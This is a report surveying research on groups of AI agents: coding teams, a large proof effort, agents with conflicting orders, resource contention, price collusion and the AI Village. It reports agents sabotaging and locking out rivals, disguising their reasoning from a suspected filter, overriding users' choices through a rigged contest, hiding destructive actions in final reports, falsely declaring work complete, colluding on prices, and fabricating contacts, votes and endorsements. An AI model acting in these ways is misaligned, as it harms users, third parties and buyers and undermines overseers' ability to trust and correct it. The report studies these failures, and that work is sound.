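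Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but merged little of their work. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the fraction of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

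Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the pull requests they opened, mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, so other agents' branches had little to conflict with. The experiment needed the second measure because 80 agents writing 80 separate programs in one repository would have a perfect merge fraction without cooperating at all.

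Sonnet 5 was the only model that kept its merge fraction high while its agents also worked on each other's files. Its code sharing was high only compared with the other models', since sharing stayed low for all five. Low sharing is not always a fault, because human teams also divide programs into parts with separate owners, and this works well as long as the parts fit together. Neither measure tests whether the parts fit, and all the groups made bad games. Anthropic found that the games did not run at human speed, had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn.

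Anthropic also tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together, the second prescribed the teams (core programming, artistic direction, play testing), and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the prompts changed only the agents' instructions. A chief executive could assign the combat system to one agent, but nothing in the software stopped a second agent from rewriting it. The agents also all ran on the same model, so they had the same habits whatever their titles.

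In an early version of the experiment, thirty agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents with the same model, scaffold and instructions have little to make them differ, whereas people would rarely choose the same name without talking. The forum was not much help then, because agents that all start together have no earlier messages to read. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

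### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Opus 4.6, one of the two models that merged so little in the game experiment, had done much better earlier in the year. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Their compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor.

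The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' latest changes into its copy, added its own work to the shared repository and removed the claim. A new session then started with an empty context window, and the agent relied on progress notes in the repository. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

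Several differences may explain why the same model did so much better here. The compiler team was small, and the merge fraction in the game experiment fell as groups grew. Each compiler agent had to deal with conflicts before it could share its work, whereas an agent using pull requests can leave one open and move on. The most important difference is probably that good tests exist for compilers, while no test could have shown the other agents whether their game was fun. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if the test is wrong.

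The tests also helped the agents divide the work, because while hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one. Carlini solved this by adding a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. A failure then pointed to the files in that selection. Each agent got a different selection, so they found different bugs.

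Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or criticising its design. He does not measure what these roles added. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, even after he introduced stricter automatic checks. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. It also needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.

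### Cursor's move from equals to planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, first gave its agents equal status, then abandoned that design. According to Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's fuller account the next month gives the figure as one to three.

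Carlini's agents also used locks, with better results. Each lock covered a single task, so two agents conflicted only if they tried to take the same task, whereas at Cursor every agent had to wait for the same file. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the whole project.

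*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026) describes what Cursor tried next. One agent planned the project, another carried out the plan with the help of workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This worked better, but it moved at the pace of the slowest worker, and the plan could not change partway through. Cursor then combined planning and execution in one agent, which had too many duties. It stopped launching workers, did their work itself, and declared the project complete when it wasn't.

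The final design has three kinds of agent:

- A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code.
- Subplanners each take over one part of the project and can divide it again.
- Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the repository, without talking to anyone, and then write a report that goes back to the planner that requested the task.

The report covers the work done, doubts and unexpected findings. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked every change before it entered the codebase, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for its approval.

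This team wrote most of a web browser in about a week, producing over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin's two posts and an interview give different figures for the team's size and speed. Lin told Willison in January that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak and that he believed they were making thousands of commits an hour. In the February post, he gave a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and wrote that most runs peaked at several hundred agents. The later written figures are safer, though commits measure only activity. Cursor never meant the browser for outside use.

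Part of that speed came from tolerating mistakes. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole group, because many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's changes. Once Cursor allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests that an agent should regularly clean up a copy of the code for release.

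Lin notes that the final design resembles some human software teams and takes this as a sign that it may be the right structure, since nobody trained the models to work that way. The resemblance is weak evidence, because Cursor's engineers chose the roles and built the software that enforces them. Cursor also changed its models and prompts along the way, so the sequence of designs is a field observation, not a test of one against another. Cursor's experience does suggest why the chief executive in Anthropic's game achieved so little. The hierarchy there existed only in the prompt, as far as Anthropic's account shows, whereas Cursor's software controlled what each role could see and whom it could reach.

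### Whether more writers help

A controlled test only partly supports Cursor's approach. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, using only the documentation and what they could learn by running each program. Teams with a lead agent scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

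The other agents were most useful for exploring the program before coding began. When the lead agent delegated only this stage and wrote and checked the code itself, it did as well as a lead that delegated throughout, at half the cost. Pairing a strong lead with weaker explorers achieved 47.5% of the improvement from an all-strong team, for 13.9% of the extra cost. Adding more than four agents to write code helped little further, because they split the program into more files for the lead to fit together.

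Samway and colleagues' result is closer to Yan's single-writer rule than to Cursor's use of hundreds of writers. It may not apply to a project the size of a browser, which one agent could hardly write in a reasonable time. The best stage to delegate also depends on the task. When Samway and colleagues gave the agents a program skeleton to fill in, delegating the writing helped most.

A team of agents can also beat a single agent when both get the same amount of time, but lose when both spend the same amount of money. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared one agent with a team on building whole repositories. On one task, using GPT-6.1 Sol, the team scored 85.4 after four hours and the single agent scored 73.0. After 20 hours, the single agent had spent as much as the team, $181, and was 6.7 points ahead. On another task, with an older model, the team was 8.7 points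 ahead at equal cost. When the agents could run some of the grading tests themselves, the single agent closed the gap.

All of these teams had one owner who wanted them to cooperate. In many companies, each programmer has a separate agent, and the agents may not know about each other. *CooperBench* (2026) tested a mild version of this by giving two agents different features to add to the same code. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, a rate around 50% lower than that of one agent adding both features. Those models are now old, and the game experiment suggests that newer ones manage shared files better, at least when they work for the same owner. Agents with conflicting orders can even sabotage each other.

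### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest team with a published description worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased model showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents took 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, much as it can check code.

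OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, and others that they can break down. All the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once.

People made the large decisions. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem, the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler result. During the run, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. Keeping the groups apart at first was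 sensible if identical agents tend to make identical choices, as the 18 matching branch names suggest.

The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens, so they spent far more of their output on work than on communication. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the problem or whether some of them led the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and that the proof relied heavily on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

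The size of the group may have mattered less than the model. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* draws on interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts in October and that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, although OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

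Large groups save time, with diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, modeled N agents running GPT-5.6 Sol as working N^λ times as fast as one, and estimated that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many agents would then work only about 3 to 5 times as fast, and use 2 to 3 times as much computation to finish the same job. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the benefit of larger groups was also mostly speed. The largest improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10, and groups of 10 or 30 caught up with groups of 100 when they had more time.

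Other evidence suggests that groups can sometimes do what one agent can't. Understanding AI describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams beat single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and on one task only a team finished. It's still unclear whether Navier–Stokes needed so many agents, because OpenAI found it too expensive to run the problem again with fewer.

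## Agents with conflicting orders or a shared resource

The coding teams and the mathematics agents each worked for one owner who wanted one result. In other cases, one agent's orders can contradict another's, or both agents can need the same limited machine. Sometimes one agent can then finish its task only by stopping the other.

### Three languages for one program

Alongside its fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tested agents with conflicting orders, based on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Each episode used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's backend, written in Python. One agent was told to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

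A run typically began with one agent putting its new version on the server and later finding another agent's version running there instead, such as the TypeScript version in place of the Rust one. A human engineer would probably ask who else was working on the server. The agents, whichever model they ran on, quickly assumed the interference was deliberate. They restored their own versions, set up ways to protect them, and then attacked the others' work. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as a rival's. By then their suspicion was correct, because each agent was defending its own version by attacking the other two.

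The runs then diverged. Some agents kept escalating, while others worked out that their rivals had different orders, not bad intentions. These agents removed their sabotage, left written apologies with the code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

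- Force: one agent ended the dispute by taking away the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the dispute, such as standing down.
- Unsettled: the dispute was still going when the run ended.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do.

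The truce rate measures only how runs ended. In some runs, agents running Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. On a server with real customers, an hour of lockouts could do lasting damage even if the agents later reached a truce.

### A contest in place of the users' orders

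In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by testing how well the application performed in each language and giving the codebase to the winner. In one episode, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its working notes it warned itself against being "seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the codebase and dropped their users' orders.

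The contest probably did not serve the three users who gave the orders, because their reasons for choosing a language may have had nothing to do with performance. A user might want Go because the company's programmers know it, or TypeScript because the rest of the application uses it. The contest did not account for such reasons, and no user had agreed to accept its result. At most one of them could get the language they had asked for, and a working program in Rust is better for everyone than a server that three agents keep breaking. But the choice belonged to the users, or to whoever employed all three of them, and the agents had no authority to make it.

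The agents could instead have stopped, left the Python version running and asked which order should stand. That would have taken some time but left the decision with people. Anthropic counts both arrangements as truces, so the 98% doesn't show how often the users got to decide. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, describing the contest as part of a trade-off between the benefits of autonomy and human oversight.

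The losing agents kept their side of the agreement, but agents don't always do so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces in a simulated vending-machine business.

### Agents that push other work aside

The three-language test shows that such fights can happen, but not how often they do. Anthropic tested only its own models, chose orders that were certain to clash, and gave the agents enough permissions to lock each other out. The three agents in a run were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a truce than it would be for a Claude agent and another company's model.

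The closest documented case outside a staged test is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which describes a "multiagent turf war" that Anthropic found while monitoring its internal traffic. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the scaffold sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of them killed each other's processes and tried to protect their own, sometimes with disguised names and decoys.

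Nobody had given these agents conflicting orders. Some of them also wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them over certain keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. This behaviour may have inspired the staged test, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The case shows only that such conflicts can happen, because Anthropic doesn't report how often agents shared a directory without fighting.

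Other developers' models also disrupt existing work. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, network ports, graphics processors and meeting rooms. In each case, something was already using the resource when the agent received a task that needed it. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the existing work failed. This rate varied with the model and scaffold, from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. In one run, a Qwen model that had to book a room for a client meeting cancelled another team's regular meeting, then reported only that it had made the booking and sent the invitations.

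Agents often interfered knowingly. They explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered anyway. Of the agents that told the user about the conflict, 65.6% interfered before the user could decide, and only 19.4% stopped and left the decision to the user. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Adding a one-sentence request to avoid affecting existing work lowered the takeover rate by only about six percentage points.

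The existing work in these cases could not retaliate or negotiate, so the benchmark covers only the first move in a conflict. Xie and colleagues point out that the 44.5% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because every case contained a conflict by design and the agents could run commands without anyone's approval. The figure does show that the tendency isn't limited to Claude or to Anthropic's set-up.

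Newer models may be more restrained. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two copies of a model competed on shared infrastructure. The software let each agent act on the other's work, but each was assigned only its own. Three older models never interfered unless the scaffold listed interference among the available actions. When the scaffold listed it, stated the payoff and rewarded agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 interfered in 0 of 100. For the older models, changing what the scaffold displayed was enough to turn interference on or off, even though the agents' permissions stayed the same.

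### A flooded job queue

Agents can also get in each other's way without attacking anyone. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent's choice was reasonable on its own. If places open at unpredictable times, an agent that checks every second will beat one that checks every minute. The slower agent then has to check as often to get its share, and once they all do, none has an advantage and the system has far more requests to handle. An agent that slows down alone only loses its turn. One program that asks 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, and 22 such programs make about 2.4 million. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity,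 so we can tell from the run how many requests the agents wasted, but not how many jobs those requests kept out.

Field data show a milder version of this problem. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied about four weeks of activity on Harvard's research computing cluster in July 2026. People running coding agents were 19.5% of the cluster's users but submitted 55.8% of its jobs. Agents queried the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next, 3.18 times for every job they submitted, compared with 1.87 times for humans. The agents often repeated the query in a tight loop until the job finished. The two groups of users may do different kinds of work, which could explain part of the difference.

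Zheng and colleagues report extra load on the scheduler but no collapse. One likely reason is that the cluster ranks jobs by factors such as how long they have waited and how much of the cluster their research group has already used. An agent that asks about its job 30 times a second doesn't move it up the queue.

*HiveMind* (2026) compares contention among agents to the problems that operating systems already solve. One solution, admission control, limits how many processes can run at once. Another, congestion control, keeps computers from overloading the internet. A sender raises its rate in small steps while its data gets through, and cuts the rate sharply, traditionally by half, when data goes missing. Either rule could be built into the software through which agents submit jobs. That would be more reliable than asking agents to be considerate, because such a request achieved little in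 Xie and colleagues' test.

Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the model cooperates. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026) tested what agents do when they can negotiate. Coding agents with separate tasks and private deadlines had to bid and bargain for time on one machine, and they kept memories between tasks. The researchers analysed more than 1,500 records of this bargaining, from eight models, and found that agents developed lasting rules, such as returning favours and giving way to a rival close to its deadline. One agent reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and kept an old promise to its own disadvantage.

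These rules depended on the memory and appeared mainly in recent, highly capable models. Older and cheaper models relied more on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. Some arrangements were unfair to outsiders. For example, agents formed coalitions and gave a partner time on the machine even though another agent had an equally good claim. The experiment doesn't show that negotiation alone would have prevented Anthropic's flood, because its scheduler let only one agent use the machine at a time.

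### Why similar agents fail together

Anthropic partly blames the similarity between agents for failures like the flooded queue. The same similarity produced 18 identical branch names in the game experiment. In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

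The same habit can hurt agents that depend on each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in a given round by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if they all betray each other. Anthropic's agents, which could communicate, all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A made-up example shows why similarity matters even if no single agent becomes less reliable. Suppose that 30 agents share a server that can handle 10 of them flooding it at once, and that each has a 10% chance of doing so. On average, three agents flood the server. If they decide independently, more than 10 will flood it about once in 11,000 runs, but if they always decide alike, all 30 will flood it about once in 10 runs. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this difference, because each agent's rate is 10% in both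 cases.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson argues that if something in a shared environment leads one agent to misbehave, other agents that encounter it may misbehave too. He cites the collective action by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a sign of how closely such failures can be linked. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one they run on, ideally from another family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way.

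The queue is a weaker example of similarity among agents than Anthropic suggests. An agent benefits from asking more often whatever model it runs on, so a mixed group would probably have flooded the system too, though more slowly. Anthropic doesn't report comparing same-model and mixed groups, but pricing experiments have done so.

### Sellers that match each other's prices

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was meant to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

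An agreed minimum price is clear evidence of collusion, but matching prices are not, because sellers in strong competition may also charge the same price. Collusion would push that price above the competitive level, but Anthropic gives no price levels. If the sellers did collude, the same readiness to compromise that ended fights over the Python program hurt buyers here. Anderson sees this as one of the hard trade-offs in training agents together, because developers want agents that cooperate and avoid needless conflict but do not collude.

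The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) illustrates how sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Four sellers each earn 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 if they all charge what a monopolist would. A seller that undercuts the others by enough can earn 0.34 for one round, a gain of 0.14. If the others then return to the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less in every later round than it would have if prices had stayed high, so after two rounds of retaliation it is worse off than if it had never undercut. Sellers that can see each other's past prices therefore have a reason to keep their own high.

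Lee measured collusion by how far the sellers' average profit had risen from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A result of 0% means the sellers earned only the competitive profit, and 100% means they earned the full monopoly profit. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and let the sellers see past prices but not communicate. Markets in which all four sellers ran Claude reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. Sellers in all-GPT markets earned no more than the competitive profit, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

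Taken together, markets that mixed models did not differ significantly in collusion from markets with a single model. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini set high prices and the other sellers stayed close to them. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly lower prices.

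Adding sellers can weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pricing game with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic reports collusion in groups of three to eight, but the results are hard to compare because it used different models and a different market and did not report price levels. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that some language-model sellers keep prices high even when their goods are identical, a case where competition between standard learning algorithms usually drives prices down.

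Keppo and colleagues also tested which differences between sellers weaken collusion. Two sellers that both aimed for long-term profit raised prices by 22%. The increase fell to 10% when one of them aimed for short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the increase was still 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. In these markets, differences in the sellers' aims or information weakened collusion more than differences in their models did.

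## The AI Village, a long-running group of agents with open-ended goals

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025 and lets anyone watch. The agents work together for a week or more on goals such as "reduce global poverty as much as you can". These goals have no score and no natural end, whereas sellers in a pricing game see their profit after every round. Nearly all the evidence from the Village is field observation, most of it by the organisers.

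### How the Village works

The agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, normally one agent per model. Each has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a memory file, and they all share a group chat. Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* lists what an agent sees before each click or chat message: the organisers' instructions, the current goal, its memory file, recent chat messages, its latest actions and a new screenshot.

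After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember. It adds this note to the end of the memory file and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the file but little of the activity it was based on. When the file gets too long, the agent has to condense it. The agent keeps the same file from one goal to the next. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page about one of the agents, gives an average of 169 computer actions an hour, so that agent gets the prompt about every 14 minutes.

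In April 2025, the AI Village had four agents running for two hours each weekday. By the end of that year, about ten were running for four hours or more. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an account by outside observer Christine Kozobarich, describes 27 agents running for eight hours a day in 2026.

At first, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, though they disagree on when. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts it midway through a merchandise contest that ended in mid-July, and Binksmith puts it in August. Since then, the organisers have usually sent one message to start a goal and up to four more a week to steer the agents. Agents can still get ideas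 from websites and incoming email. By August 2026 the organisers were also running a second, smaller Village of 11 agents that people could talk to.

### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025 the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. An agent running OpenAI's o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts they could invite. The list did not exist, but every agent came to accept that it did. Tekofsky blames sycophancy, a readiness to agree with whatever others say, and reports that the group lost more than eight hours because of the list. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this was at least four working days, or about a sixth of the time the agents had for the goal.

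The 93-person list may have come from o3's habit of inventing data and later treating it as real. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3 got stuck while opening a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. A later summary in the memory file could keep the name but omit that o3 had invented it. o3 stood out for this habit when Tekofsky compared the models, but she doesn't trace the list itself to a placeholder. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports that o3 also made up a phone, a budget and merchandise sales.

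The other agents could check o3's claims. While they were planning the same event, viewers pressed them to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. o3 announced a result in its own favour without counting, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then counted the votes and found 9 of 13 against. That claim was easy to disprove because the votes were in the chat. A missing contact list was harder to check because agents often failed to share files that did exist, so the others couldn't easily tell whether o3 had invented it. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

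### A rejection that became an endorsement

In October 2025, while the agents were working on a poverty goal, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The Claude agents promoted it by emailing charities. Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 4.1 understood its rejection correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite reply showed that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also validated it, and that this was "social proof". The agents put the phrase in their memory files as something to use in later emails, and the claim then grew:

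- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded. In fact, o3 had tested that.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
- Opus 4.1, despite its own rejection, wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

By the end, Kozobarich reports, agents were telling charities that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and that it had cut manual screening time by 90%.

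Forgetting can't fully explain this. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, so it saw both in every prompt and still repeated the claim. The agents also exaggerated without a shared mistake to start from when their next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. Most of the Claude agents began with accurate emails to journalists and podcast hosts, but after five to ten emails they were inventing claims again. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. Writing one sales pitch after another seems to have been enough to produce false claims. In the Heifer case, the group also contributed a shared initial error and a phrase that made it sound like evidence.

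Across the two goals, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The organisers responded by telling agents not to send unsolicited email. They later built a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting people, and they approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient.

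Whether the agents lied depends on what they intended, which is hard to establish. Tekofsky wrote in November 2025 that the organisers had not noticed any case in which an agent said in its reasoning that it would lie and then did so. They then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. This count excludes messages that misled people without a stated intention to deceive, such as the Heifer emails, for which Tekofsky found no such intention. The summaries may also have left out intentions that the full reasoning contained.

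### A document the humans could not disprove

Kozobarich describes a group of agents that imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs recorded a day of searching and discussion, but this was not evidence that the document existed. In a later history of the Village, an agent called the incident "formative" and praised the agents because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

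Kozobarich doesn't date the incident or name the agents, so it is hard to know how many held this view or for how long. A better-documented case comes from a game the agents built together in early 2026. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and those that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the game's code. The agents could vote out suspected saboteurs, and they voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure made it look suspicious. The next day, an organiser explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged the explanation but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory file that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later session of the agent that wrote this would start with the accusation in its memory, but not the organiser's correction.

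Even timestamped records did not always settle a dispute. In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in the record, although it was correct.

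### How a guess becomes shared history

Suppose an agent looks for a guest list, can't find one, and notes "guest list, about 90 names, placeholder until I find the real one". When its memory file gets too long, the agent shortens this to "guest list, about 90 names". In the next session, it has no reason to doubt the note and mentions the list in the group chat. Four other agents plan around the list and record it in their own memory files. If the first agent later doubts that the list exists, it will find messages in the chat and entries in four other memory files that seem to confirm it.

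Such agreement looks like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that an agent's check is four times as likely to confirm a real list as an imaginary one, and that the odds are even beforehand. After one check, the odds are 4 to 1 that the list is real. Five independent checks would raise them to

4⁵ = 1,024 to 1

If one agent checked and the other four only repeated its answer, the odds are still 4 to 1, even though the chat contains five confirmations, just as it would if all five had checked. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would need to know how each of the others got its answer, and summaries tend to drop that detail.

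Agents in the Village also rarely refuse each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to 97% of 332 requests from other agents, and they agreed to 96% of its 119 requests, according to AI Digest. These figures cover requests to do something, not to believe something. Still, when an agent almost always says yes, its agreement is weak evidence that an idea is good.

When agents compress their memories, they can add errors as well as remove doubts. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on social networks were talking to themselves in circles, and noted which threads to avoid. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares the memory file before and after the agent shortened it. The shortened version described the same threads as a danger to the agent's sanity that could cause "context collapse within the simulation". This is the most direct evidence that rewriting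 can change a note's meaning, although it concerns one note by one agent.

Longer context windows would make compression less frequent, but agents would still have to decide what a later session needs to know. Better records also don't help much if nobody reads them. The agents can ask questions about the Village's history, and another model answers from the full chat transcript. Kozobarich found that the agents still write onboarding guides without showing them to new agents, and have to relearn lessons they had already recorded. According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document the Village, but many of the memories in it are distorted or missing.

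A group can also correct a false belief. *Saving Gemini* describes how, by June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was sabotaging its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini then ran basic network tests that disproved the theory, and withdrew it the same afternoon. Persuasion by the other agents may have helped, but the agents also got Gemini to test its belief against something outside the group. Laboratory experiments have since measured how readily agents adopt false beliefs from each other.

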